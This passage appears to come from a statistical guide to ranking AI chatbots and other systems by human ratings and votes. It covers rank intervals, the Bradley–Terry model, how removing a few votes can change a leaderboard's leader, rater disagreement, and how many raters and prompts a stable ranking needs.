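If all the intervals in step 2 are correct, every count in step 3 is too, so all the rank intervals are correct together in at least 95% of surveys. This requires a larger multiplier in step 2 than the usual 1.96. For seven systems with equal standard errors, the multiplier is 2.95, slightly less than Bonferroni's 3.04 because it accounts for the overlap between pairs.

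In the next example, seven assistants again have 45 raters each and a standard deviation of 1, but their scores now range from 3.40 to 4.30. The gap between two assistants has to exceed 0.62 points to be statistically significant.

| Assistant | Score | Definitely better | Definitely worse | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.30 | none | F, G | 1 to 5 |
| B | 4.10 | none | G | 1 to 6 |
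| C | 4.05 | none | G | 1 to 6 |
| D | 3.90 | none | none | 1 to 7 |
| E | 3.75 | none | none | 1 to 7 |
| F | 3.60 | A | none | 2 to 7 |
| G | 3.40 | A, B, C | none | 4 to 7 |

The survey settles the order of only 4 of the 21 pairs, even though the first and last assistants are 0.90 points apart. It rules out F and G as the best, but any of the other five could be. That may be all a buyer needs, but the survey gives no information about where D and E rank.

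Rank intervals can be narrower than this. Mogstad and colleagues applied their method to the 2018 PISA tests, which compare the school performance of 15-year-olds across countries, and found that only a few countries could plausibly be in the top three. But in a ranking of all US counties by social mobility, they often could not tell whether a county was near the top or the bottom. They also describe a stepwise refinement that, like Holm's correction, lowers the threshold for the remaining comparisons once some systems have been ruled out. The refinement has to guard against declaring the worse system better, as well as against finding a difference where there is none. The free software package *csranks* (2024) computes the intervals.

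A narrower kind of interval covers the rank of one system at a time. It suits a company that decided in advance to look only at its own product. Readers of a league table usually look at whichever system came first, so they need simultaneous intervals, which remain valid whichever system they pick out afterwards. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) makes this point about AI test scores. It also tries ignoring differences in accuracy of less than 2%, and some models whose ranks had been clearly separate then had overlapping ones.

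Chatbot Arena, now named Arena, uses a simpler rule for the "rank spread" it publishes for each model. It counts another model as definitely better only if the two models' separate confidence intervals don't overlap. In the seven-assistant example, this rule requires a gap of 0.58 points and gives the same rank intervals as the table. But if the separate intervals are ordinary 95% ones, the required gap doesn't grow with the number of models. With a hundred equally good models, the top and bottom scores would be about 5 standard errors apart on average, while the rule requires a gap of only 3.9, so it would almost always count some model as definitely better than another that is equally good.

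### When resampling misleads

Many analysts use the bootstrap because it is easy to program. They resample the raters thousands of times, recompute the ranking each time, and report how often each system came first or the range of ranks it held in 95% of the resamples.

The bootstrap works for two systems, or when the gaps are large compared with their standard errors. With three or more nearly tied systems, it can fail badly. Each draw starts from the observed scores, so the bootstrap treats chance differences in those scores as real and adds more random variation. In a typical survey of the seven equal chatbots, the leader comes first in about half of the bootstrap draws and the last-placed chatbot in fewer than 1%, although each would come first in one in seven real repeats of the survey.

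Mogstad and colleagues show that when more than two systems are tied, these rank intervals contain the true ranks less often than stated, and that their coverage falls towards zero as the number of systems grows. The bootstrap is still useful for finding the multiplier in step 2 of their method, because it estimates the errors in the gaps between scores well enough. But a rank jumps by a whole place when two scores cross, so small errors in near-tied scores have large effects on the ranking.

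### The Bradley–Terry model

Sites that collect votes between two answers have an extra step, because they have to turn wins and losses into scores before they can rank anything. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each system i a score θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two systems with equal scores each have a 50% probability of beating the other. Only differences between scores matter, so one system's score can be fixed at zero. The fitted scores make the observed votes as likely as possible, which happens when each system's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

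Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A and C never meet. A 60% win rate corresponds to a score difference of ln(60 ÷ 40) = 0.405, so if C's score is set to 0, B scores 0.405 and A scores 0.811. In Elo points, A leads B by 70 and C by 141. These scores imply that A would beat C 69% of the time. Such estimates are useful on a site with 50 models, where many pairs rarely meet.

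Now suppose that A and C are compared directly and split 100 votes evenly. No set of scores can match all three results, and the best compromise is 0.27 for A, 0.13 for B and 0 for C. These scores give A a 53% chance of beating B, although A won 60% of their votes. A single score per system cannot represent that C may be unusually good at whatever A is bad at.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even when the formula behind the scores is only approximately true. The Chatbot Arena site counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

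Because every score depends on all the votes, a vote can affect which system ranks first even if it doesn't compare the top two. In any given matchup, the less expected result has more influence on the scores. If the model gives the leader a 90% chance of beating a weak opponent, a loss lowers the leader's score about nine times as much as a win raises it.

### Two votes out of 57,477

How few votes would someone have to remove to change the leader? Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the answer on several voting platforms. Trying every combination of votes is impossible, so they use a shortcut:

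1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model and take the leader and a close rival.
2. Estimate how much the gap between them would change if each vote counted slightly less.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a chosen limit.
4. Refit the model without those votes and check whether the leader has changed.

Step 4 means every reported change is real. The method can still miss a smaller set of votes whose removal would produce the same change, because votes that seem to have little effect individually may matter together. The numbers below are therefore upper limits on how many votes must be removed.

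The last column repeats the exercise for groups of statistically tied leaders. Here Huang and colleagues give each model a bootstrap confidence interval and rank it below only the models whose intervals lie entirely above its own.

| Platform | Votes | Removals that change the leader | Removals that change the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
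| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Search Arena (chatbots with web search) | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-bench (58 expert raters) | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

In an earlier version of the analysis that left out ties, removing 9 comparisons changed the ranking on Chatbot Arena, and removing 83 of 2,575 changed it on MT-bench. How ties are treated therefore affects how fragile a ranking looks.

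Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena moved OpenAI's GPT-4-0125-preview above another version of GPT-4. Both votes were losses for GPT-4-0125-preview, one to Vicuna-13b, in 22nd place, on how to package Python code, and the other to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, in 45th place, on programming projects for a student's CV. Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, which rated GPT-4's answer clearly better each time. They suggest that influential votes may be outliers, where the rater chose differently from how most users would. In MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*, senior author Tamara Broderick said the users may have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

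This is weak evidence that rater error is common. The search favours surprising votes by design, and tens of thousands of honest votes will include some wins for the 45th-best model. It also removes only votes that hurt one side. The rival may have had equally odd losses, and removing those too could restore the original order. Huang and colleagues also tested historical results from the NBA, the American basketball league, where misclicks are not a factor, and found that removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

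### Would an honest interval have shown this already?

The two GPT-4 versions at the top of Chatbot Arena were practically tied. Huang and colleagues ran 100 trials, each removing a random 1% of the votes, and the leader changed in 23 of them. Removing a random 1% shifts a gap by only about a tenth of its standard error, so the gap between the two models must have been less than a tenth of its standard error. Any proper confidence interval for the gap would have had zero almost in the middle.

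On the other platforms, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials. This only shows that the leads were larger than about 0.2 standard errors, and a lead of that size is far from significant.

The percentages in the table also depend heavily on how many votes a platform has. If two systems split N votes almost evenly, a lead of z standard errors amounts to z × √N votes, so removing z ÷ √N of all the votes is enough to cancel it. For a lead that is just significant, this share is 0.8% with 57,477 votes, 3.4% with 3,355 and 20% with 100. By this measure, a poll of 100 people looks much more robust than Chatbot Arena, although its estimate is far less precise. Huang and colleagues attribute MT-bench's robustness to its expert raters and carefully written prompts, which may well have helped, but some of it comes from MT-bench having fewer votes.

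The paper responds to this reply in the last column of the table. Even when models with overlapping intervals share a place, a few dozen votes can change the leading group on Chatbot Arena and Search Arena. But on those two platforms and on Vision Arena, the change added another model to the group. On Webdev Arena, a sole leader had to share first place. These changes show that membership in a group of tied leaders can easily change when a model is close to the cut-off, as with any sharp cut-off, but they don't show that using the intervals led to the wrong leader.

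Huang and colleagues argue more persuasively that bootstrapping votes treats each one as an independent draw, even though one person may vote on many prompts and similar people tend to write similar prompts. The intervals are then too narrow, and a lead can look significant when it rests on the tastes of a few frequent voters. Removing votes doesn't require them to be independent, so it can expose such a lead, but it can't show how wide the interval should have been.

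## Why do raters disagree, and what does it do to a ranking?

Two people who score the same chatbot answer often disagree. One may be a stricter marker or care more about tone than accuracy, or may have misread the question. Some of these differences can change which system comes first, while others have no effect on the order. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for educational and behavioural tests, separates them by treating each rating as a sum:

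rating = overall average + system quality + rater leniency + item difficulty + rater-by-system taste + item-by-system variation + residual noise

Leniency is a rater's tendency to score every system high or low. Item difficulty has a similar effect, since a hard prompt lowers every system's score. Taste is a rater's tendency to like a particular system more than other raters do. Item-by-system variation arises because a system may be good at recipes and bad at tax questions. Residual noise is everything else, including moods and misclicks.

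### Leniency cancels and taste doesn't

Suppose three people score the same answers from two systems.

| Rater | System A | System B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Generous | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Fond of B | 2 | 4 | −2 |

The harsh and generous raters are two points apart on both systems, but both score A one point higher than B, so their difference in leniency doesn't affect the comparison. If the harsh rater scored only A and the generous one scored only B, B would win by 4 to 3. The third rater's taste does affect the comparison, even when everyone scores both systems. Adding that rater cuts A's average lead from one point to zero.

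Differences in raters' leniency affect the comparison when a different group scores each product, as in the MeasuringU survey. These differences partly average out over 50 people per group but still add to the standard error.

In a fully crossed test, where every rater scores every system on every item, researchers can estimate taste separately from noise. *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) reports such a test. Eight language models summarised the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis, and three fluent Bangla speakers scored every summary from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings. The raters' average scores were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35, while the systems' averages ranged only from 3.33 to 3.67. Differences in leniency between raters accounted for 22% of the total variation in the ratings, and the choice of system accounted for 0.7%.

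All three people rated everything, so that leniency was harmless, but their tastes also differed. One rater ranked the systems almost in order of how many emojis they used, while another slightly favoured the systems that used fewer. Leaving out one rater changed the winner in two of three cases. Claude 3 Haiku came first when one rater was left out and last when another was.

### An error that more items can't reduce

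In a fully crossed test with R raters and I items, leniency and item difficulty drop out of the gap between two systems. So does any rater's dislike of a particular item, as long as it applies to both systems. The remaining parts give

variance of the gap = 2 × (rater-by-system variance ÷ R + item-by-system variance ÷ I + residual variance ÷ RI)

The 2 is there because each system contributes its own errors. More items reduce the second and third terms, but only more raters reduce the first.

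Sadab and Sakhawat's results supply most of the numbers. Their analysis of variance gives a mean square of 20.25 for the rater-by-system interaction and 0.64 for the residual. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by the 290 sentences gives a rater-by-system variance of 0.068, or about 0.07. If the item-by-system variance is 0.2, which is an assumption, the variance of a gap is

2 × (0.07 ÷ 3 + 0.2 ÷ 290 + 0.64 ÷ 870) = 0.050

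The standard error is the square root, 0.22 points, and nearly all of it comes from taste. The next table shows what other designs would achieve with the same variances.

| Raters | Items | Ratings per system | Standard error of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 290 | 870 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 2,900 | 8,700 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 29 | 870 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 290 | 8,700 | 0.08 |

Spreading the same 870 ratings over 30 people would cut the standard error by more than a third, while using ten times as many sentences would hardly reduce it.

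The usual analysis in research on language technology averages the raters' scores for each item and then tests the gap across items, which leaves differences in the raters' taste out of the standard error. By that analysis, 19 of the 28 pairs of systems in the emoji test differed significantly, and 13 still did after the Holm correction. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three raters as a sample from a larger population, no pair differed significantly. But this second analysis had a standard error of 0.22, which gave it 80% power only for gaps of about 0.6 points, nearly twice the gap between first and last place.

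Both analyses are legitimate, but they support different claims. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on generalizability theory, explains the choice. If the raters are the only people whose opinion matters, the analyst can treat them as fixed, and their tastes count as part of the systems' true scores. If the raters stand in for other people, as they do in nearly every published ranking, their tastes are a source of error. The tutorial also distinguishes errors that change an order from errors that shift all scores together. Leniency does only the latter in a crossed test, but it matters again when someone compares a score with one from another panel. (Kishore's example uses simulated data with language models as raters, so its numbers say nothing about people.)

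Sadab and Sakhawat calculated that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters with the same sentences, and that three raters could never produce one. Even 27 may be too few. The calculation depends on an estimate of how much the systems truly differ, but even if all eight systems were equally good, the tastes of three raters would on average spread the scores more widely than was observed. An estimate of taste from only three people is very rough, though.

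Detailed marking rules can nearly eliminate differences in leniency between raters. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), three raters graded AI-written code against a fixed rubric, and the variance between raters was 0.0014, compared with a residual variance of 2.80. The analysis didn't estimate differences in taste separately. Satisfaction surveys can't use such a rubric because they ask for people's own opinions.

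### Two hundred ratings can be worth 42

When one person gives many ratings, they resemble each other, so each new one adds less information than a rating from someone new. The design effect measures the loss. If each rater gives m ratings and any two from the same person have a correlation of r,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Suppose ten raters give 20 ratings each, and ratings from the same person have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 200 ratings carry about as much information as 42 independent ones (200 ÷ 4.8). An analyst who treats all 200 as independent will report an interval less than half as wide as it should be. Collecting more ratings from the same ten people could never raise the equivalent number above 50 (10 ÷ 0.2). Forty people giving five ratings each would provide the equivalent of 111 independent ratings.

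The correlation to use in the design effect depends on what is being estimated. For one system's average score, the correlation can be high because each person's leniency affects all their ratings in the same way. When the same people score two systems, their leniency cancels out of the gap between the scores and only their taste for one system over the other remains, so the design effect is usually smaller.

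Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023) checked how much this matters in practice by repeating 113 of Google's listening tests of synthetic speech (*MOS vs. AB*). Each test had about 1,000 ratings, one per recording. Some tests produced a mean opinion score for one voice. In others, listeners rated how much better or worse one recording sounded than another, on a scale from −3 to +3. Accurate standard errors would predict the average difference between the original and repeated results.

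| | Single-voice score | Comparison of two voices |
|---|---|---|
| Actual average difference between runs | 0.068 | 0.050 |
| Predicted by ordinary standard errors | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Predicted by standard errors clustered by listener | 0.069 | 0.045 |

Camp and colleagues estimated that ordinary standard errors were 2.83 times too small for single-voice scores and 1.67 times too small for comparisons. Squaring 2.83 gives a design effect of about 8, so a typical test of 1,000 ratings was about as precise as 120 independent ratings.

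The clustered figures come from a version of the bootstrap that draws whole listeners at random, with all their ratings, instead of single ratings. Correcting the sample size with the design effect worked equally well. When the ratings were shuffled among imaginary listeners who had the same number of ratings as the real ones, the standard errors fell back to roughly their ordinary size, so the increase came from real similarities within each listener's ratings.

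Clustering would also answer Huang and colleagues' objection that Chatbot Arena's intervals treat every vote as independent, if the site can tell which votes came from the same person. But a handful of raters is too few to estimate how much people vary, and the results apply only to the sort of raters who took part. Finkelstein, Camp and Clark (2023), in *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations*, point out that an ordinary interval for a single test also leaves out variation from how the raters are picked and from changes in individual raters over time.

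### What agreement coefficients measure

Researchers often support a ranking by reporting how well their raters agreed. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the things people rate:

ICC = variance between outputs ÷ (variance between outputs + variance from raters and noise)

An ICC of 1 means that raters always give an output the same score, and an ICC near 0 means that their scores have almost nothing in common. Some versions of the ICC count differences in leniency as disagreement, and others ignore them. Versions also differ in whether they measure the reliability of a single rating or of a panel's average. In the emoji test, the ICC was 0.12 for one rater and 0.28 for the average of three.

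Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement within items with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

For numerical scores, disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings. Observed disagreement is calculated from pairs of ratings of the same item, and expected disagreement from all pairs in the data. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, and negative when they agree less than that. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings.

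Suppose one rater gives three systems 1, 2 and 3 points and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The two ratings of each system differ by 2, so the observed disagreement, which is the average squared difference, is 4. The average squared difference over all 15 pairs of the six ratings is also 4, so alpha is 0. Yet both raters put the systems in the same order, and an ordinary correlation between their scores is 1. Alpha counts the second rater's leniency as disagreement, although leniency can't affect the ranking here.

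Averaging over many items can also produce a stable ranking when raters agree poorly. Suppose three raters score two systems on 200 items. System A is truly 0.3 points better, no rater has a personal preference for either system, and the residual noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the items vary in difficulty with a standard deviation of 0.5, the ICC for one rater is about 0.11, almost the same as in the emoji test. But the standard error of A's lead is only 0.09, so A comes first in more than 99.9% of surveys. Unlike this random noise, the emoji raters' tastes did not average out, even over 290 items.

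In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), raters marked errors in computer-written texts. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.37 on individual tokens (words or parts of words) but 0.90 on each system's total errors. The exception was the misleading category, which raters couldn't agree on.

Agreement also depends on what people are rating. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), alpha was 0.01 when raters scored how faithfully a system's answers followed its sources. The average score was 4.78 out of 5, so nearly every answer got top marks and there was little variation for raters to agree on. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found much higher agreement when it compared three systems of clearly different quality than when it compared six, several of which were similar. A low coefficient may therefore mean only that the systems are similar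 in quality.

### When raters agree on the wrong thing

Raters can agree closely and still produce a worthless ranking, because any preference they share counts as agreement. If every rater is impressed by long answers, the agreement coefficient will be high and the system with the longest answers will rank well, even if its answers are no more useful. Kishore added this kind of bias to the simulated data, and the standard checks of reliability and agreement did not detect it. Only a separate test that compared scores with answer length revealed it.

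*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports a real case from SummEval, a public 2021 dataset of 1,600 news article summaries written by 16 systems and scored by three experts and five paid crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another. One worker's scores correlated at 0.62 with the average of the other four, and the panel's average had a reliability of 0.83, where 1 would mean no random error.

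But differences between the systems explained only about 1% of the variance in the crowd's scores, which is what chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. The two panels' scores were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.07 or less. A reader who saw only the 0.83 would have trusted a ranking based on the crowdworkers' scores, even though its order would have been close to random.

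The reason for this is unclear. The panels had the same instructions, but the experts scored the summaries twice and could see each other's first scores before the second round, which would have brought their scores closer together. Narayanan also stresses that the data show only that the panels measured different things, not which panel was right. The practical advice is to check whether the ratings distinguish between systems at all, because ratings can be reliable without doing so.

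### Carelessness and changes of mind

Some disagreement comes from raters who aren't paying attention. Researchers can remove part of it with attention checks, but the amount they remove varies widely. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people compare pairs of AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. Fraud, where people invent an identity or automate their answers, is a separate problem about whom a survey reaches.

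Attentive people also contradict themselves. Ten participants in the same study returned after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. This figure was 74% when they had first called the answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few people, these percentages are rough.

If a person's choices match a settled preference with probability q and otherwise go the other way, two choices by that person will agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². An agreement rate of 0.68 gives q = 0.8, so one vote in five would go against the voter's settled preference. If 60% of people truly prefer system A, it would then win only 56% of votes. This simple kind of inconsistency doesn't reverse the order, but it makes the lead harder to detect. Distinguishing a 56% win rate from chance with 80%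 power takes about 544 votes, compared with 196 for a 60% win rate.

People can be inconsistent in their own ratings. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored almost the same exchange twice. The pairs came from PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings from 1,500 people. In 20% of them, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers also classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges. They judged that in 25 the person had no real opinion to report, and that in 14 the person had formed an opinion on the spot, depending on what came to mind. Only four looked like misreadings or similar mistakes.

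In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, the less consistent raters gave scores 13 points lower on average. Removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency can push results in one direction instead of averaging out. However, part of the pattern could arise because people who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. It is also unclear whether the same holds for ratings of satisfaction.

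### Differences between groups

People also differ in ways that persist when they answer again, and some of these differences vary with age or nationality. The largest study of this is HUMAINE, by the survey-recruitment company Prolific, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). The study covered 28 models and recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK. Participants chose their own topic, talked to two unnamed models at once, and then picked the better one or declared a tie.

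Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Below the top few places, many models were statistically indistinguishable. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth.

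Some of this movement must be chance. Because the groups were of broadly similar size, chance should move ranks by roughly the same amount whether researchers divide people by age, politics or ethnicity. Chance therefore accounts for at most about 1.3 places, the movement for ethnicity, and a good part of the age effect is probably real.

Petrova and colleagues estimated separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics and added them together, which would miss a preference found only in, say, young conservatives. They tested whether the effects were additive using how often people declared ties. In the US, the effects of age and politics were almost additive, but in the UK, adding the separate effects of politics and ethnicity left about half of the variation between their combinations unexplained. Some of those combinations had very few comparisons (26 in the smallest), so the misfit may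 be partly noise.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gave earlier evidence of the same kind. Its ratings come from people born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 models in late 2023, all long superseded. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and LLaMA 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Asia. Rankings also varied by topic. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

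Chance also contributes a lot to these shifts. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 participants, the top ten models were almost tied. In their simulations of small panels that each chose one model for everyone, smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the wider population rated poorly. Panels of 100 white Americans chose well for the population as a whole, but they chose worse for non-white people than representative panels did. No model could please everyone, and even the most popular one in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite among the four they saw.

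Balancing a panel by age or country doesn't remove differences in taste, because people within the same group also disagree. The three emoji raters disagreed even though they were all university-educated and of similar age.

### Should a survey average disagreement away?

Dataset builders have traditionally assumed that each item has one correct label and treated disagreement as error to be averaged out. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces how this view lost support. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often comes from ambiguous items, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that it persisted as they collected more ratings of the same items. Barbara Plank named this disagreement "human label variation". Supporters of an approach called perspectivism go further and want datasets to keep each person's answer instead of a single label. Kirk and colleagues similarly recommend showing where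 individuals disagree in their chatbot ratings before combining them.

Ghafouri and colleagues object that averaging opinions and preserving them both assume that people have opinions, and someone who rates the same greeting at 10 and at 100 probably doesn't. They argue that the absence of an opinion and a real difference in values need different treatment, in reply to the suggestion that better statistical models of noise could absorb such answers. They concede that nobody has yet shown that filtering out inconsistent raters improves the AI models trained on the ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) adds that a rater may find several answers defensible and pick one only because the form allows a single choice, which is neither error nor a difference of opinion.

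A person who prefers the less popular chatbot hasn't made a mistake, so the older view of disagreement as error is hard to defend for satisfaction ratings. Suppose half the raters give system A 5 points and system B 3, while the other half do the reverse. Both systems average 4, and surveying more people would only confirm the tie, even though every rater has a strong preference. A company buying one assistant for all its staff may still need the average, but someone choosing for themselves would learn more from knowing what kind of person prefers each system.

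The best argument for averaging is that small surveys can rarely distinguish a difference between groups from chance. Under the earlier assumptions for people who rate both systems, detecting an overall gap of 0.2 points requires 196 raters, while detecting a 0.2-point difference in that gap between two equally large age groups requires 784. Comparing several age groups, regions and professions requires even more raters because of the correction for multiple tests.

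Even a small survey can measure how much taste varies between individuals, but only if each person rates each system more than once, preferably on different items. With a single rating per person and system, researchers can't tell a lasting preference from a passing mood.

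## How many raters and how many prompts does a stable ranking need?

When systems differ clearly, 100 to 200 raters, or a few dozen votes per pair, can be enough to rank them stably. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), 1,915 people compared seven speech systems in ten Indian languages. Samples of 100 to 200 of these raters gave nearly the same ranking as the full set. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) examined Chatbot Arena votes on 23 pairs of chatbots in which one had a fairly wide lead. For 15 pairs, 25 votes reliably identified the preferred chatbot. Seven more needed 50, and the last needed 100.

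These numbers don't apply to systems that are nearly tied, which can take thousands of votes to separate. The two studies also define a stable result differently, and both definitions are fairly lenient.

### What a rank correlation of 0.95 allows

In the speech study, raters heard two unnamed systems read the same sentence, then chose one or said that both were good or both bad. They made over 120,000 comparisons, about 63 each. Anand and colleagues turned the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, repeated this with smaller samples, and compared each ranking with the full one using Spearman's rank correlation. For K systems, this is

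ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (K × (K² − 1))

The target was a correlation of 0.95 between rankings, where 1 means identical and −1 means reversed. Reaching it took about 100 raters with seven systems and about 200 with five. With 200 raters, it took about 1,000 sentences for rankings of five or seven systems and about 500 for rankings of three.

The target correlation of 0.95 probably explains part of why five systems need more raters than seven. When two neighbours swap places, the correlation falls to 0.96 with seven systems but to 0.90 with five, so only the ranking of seven can meet the target with a swap. If 0.95 is an average over many samples, however, a ranking of five could have a swap in half of them and still meet it. The correlation is also the same whether the swap is at the bottom or at the top, where it changes the winner.

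The 100 raters were enough partly because these systems were far apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS led by 72 points on an Elo-like scale, and the last system trailed the one above it by 137. With 100 raters, the average 95% interval was about 21 points wide, which is narrow enough to separate most systems from those next to them in the ranking. But ElevenLabs v3 and Sonic 3, which shared second place, were only 5 points apart, and the full set of comparisons couldn't separate them. On the standard Elo scale, a lead that small means a win rate of about 50.8%. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 32,000 direct comparisons.

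The result also pools ten languages, so 100 evenly spread raters would include only about ten per language. Gemini came first in nine languages and was nearly level with ElevenLabs in the tenth, but the order of the next three systems varied. Rankings also depended on the sentences used, and a system called Speech 2.8 HD ranked fifth overall but first on sentences designed as a stress test. A company that needs a voice for Tamil customer service can't assume that 100 raters from all over India will find the right one.

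### When 25 votes are enough

Han and Kim had about 120 votes for each pair of chatbots. They noted which chatbot won overall, then drew 1,000 random samples of 25, 50 or 100 votes. They considered a sample size large enough if at least 95% of the samples had the same winner as the full set.

Picking the right leader is easier than showing that the lead is statistically significant. For a win rate near 50%, the usual normal approximation gives the number of votes needed to pick the right leader 95% of the time:

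n ≈ 0.68 ÷ (win rate − 0.5)²

Getting a significant result with 80% power takes about three times as many votes as picking the leader. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends planning for 90% power, which takes about four times as many votes as picking the leader.

| True win rate | Right leader in 95% of samples | Significant, 80% power | Significant, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
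| 70% | 17 votes | 49 | 66 |
| 60% | 68 | 196 | 263 |
| 55% | about 270 | 784 | about 1,050 |
| 52% | about 1,700 | 4,900 | about 6,600 |

By this formula, 25 votes are enough only when about two-thirds of people prefer the same system. Someone with just 25 votes usually can't tell whether that many do. If 14 of the 25 prefer system A, its true win rate could easily be 50% or 66%.

Han and Kim's count leaves out the ten pairs in which the winner got less than 60% of the votes. It also leaves out ties and votes that both answers were bad, which made up 27% of the votes at that stage of the filtering. At that rate, it takes about 34 voters to get 25 usable votes. The full set of votes for each pair is itself a small sample, with a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so some of the 60% win rates may really be 55%, and drawing smaller samples from the same votes can't reveal this.

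Closely matched models are common enough to affect how many votes a ranking needs. Among 34 pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 votes each, Lee found that six had win rates between 40% and 60%. The typical lead among these six was about 57% to 43%, which takes roughly 500 votes to detect with 90% power. The share of close comparisons was 14% in a dataset of AI-generated images and 41% on a platform for comparing code.

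Lee proves that if the systems' differences are spread over many types of prompt, no way of allocating votes, including concentrating them on the most revealing prompts, does much better than sampling each type in proportion to how common it is. A curated set of prompts can help. For the same pairs of models, win rates varied about a third less between prompts on MT-bench, which uses a fixed set of structured tasks, than on Chatbot Arena. However, such a set covers less of what people ask chatbots to do.

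Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the lead and work out how many more votes to collect. In the worked example, a system wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, so the full survey needs about 731 votes. But the 95% interval for that win rate runs from 42% to 69%. About 75 votes would be enough if the true win rate is 69%, while no number of votes would be enough if it is 50%, so a pilot this small is useful only for spotting a very large lead.

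### Stable ranking probability

With more than two systems, a survey can get some pairs right and others wrong. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, propose a stricter measure than a rank correlation:

1. Run a survey and list every pair of systems with a significant difference.
2. Repeat the survey with the same design.
3. Count the repeat as a success only if it puts every listed pair in the same order. The differences don't have to be significant the second time.

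The stable ranking probability is the share of successes over all ordered pairs of surveys with that design. A pair counts as a success only if every significant difference in the first survey keeps its direction in the second. If the first survey finds 50 significant differences, and each has an independent 99% chance of keeping its direction, the probability of success is only 61%.

The measure can also overstate reliability. A survey that finds no significant differences has none to reproduce, so every repeat counts as a success. A very small survey could therefore score well by finding nothing, so the measure is informative only alongside the number of differences found. This was less of a problem for Riley and colleagues, because many of their systems differed so much that nearly every simulated survey detected a difference.

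Riley and colleagues tested survey designs on machine translations from 2022. Fifteen systems translated 181 documents from English into German, and 13 translated the same documents into Chinese. Both counts include a human translation. Seven professional translators rated the German output and six rated the Chinese. They marked each error and its severity, and a formula converted the marks into a score. Three translators rated each translation, which gave nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages. The researchers then simulated smaller surveys by drawing from these ratings.

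The clearest gain came from giving the same rater all the systems' translations of a document. In German, this roughly doubled the probability of a stable ranking compared with assigning translations to raters without restriction. A rater's leniency then affects every system's scores alike, and so does the rater's reaction to a particular document, such as a strong view on how to translate legal prose. Giving each rater one translation from every system, but from different documents, cancels only the leniency, and it generally did worse. A panel test of chatbots can easily copy the better design by showing each rater every system's answer to the same prompt.

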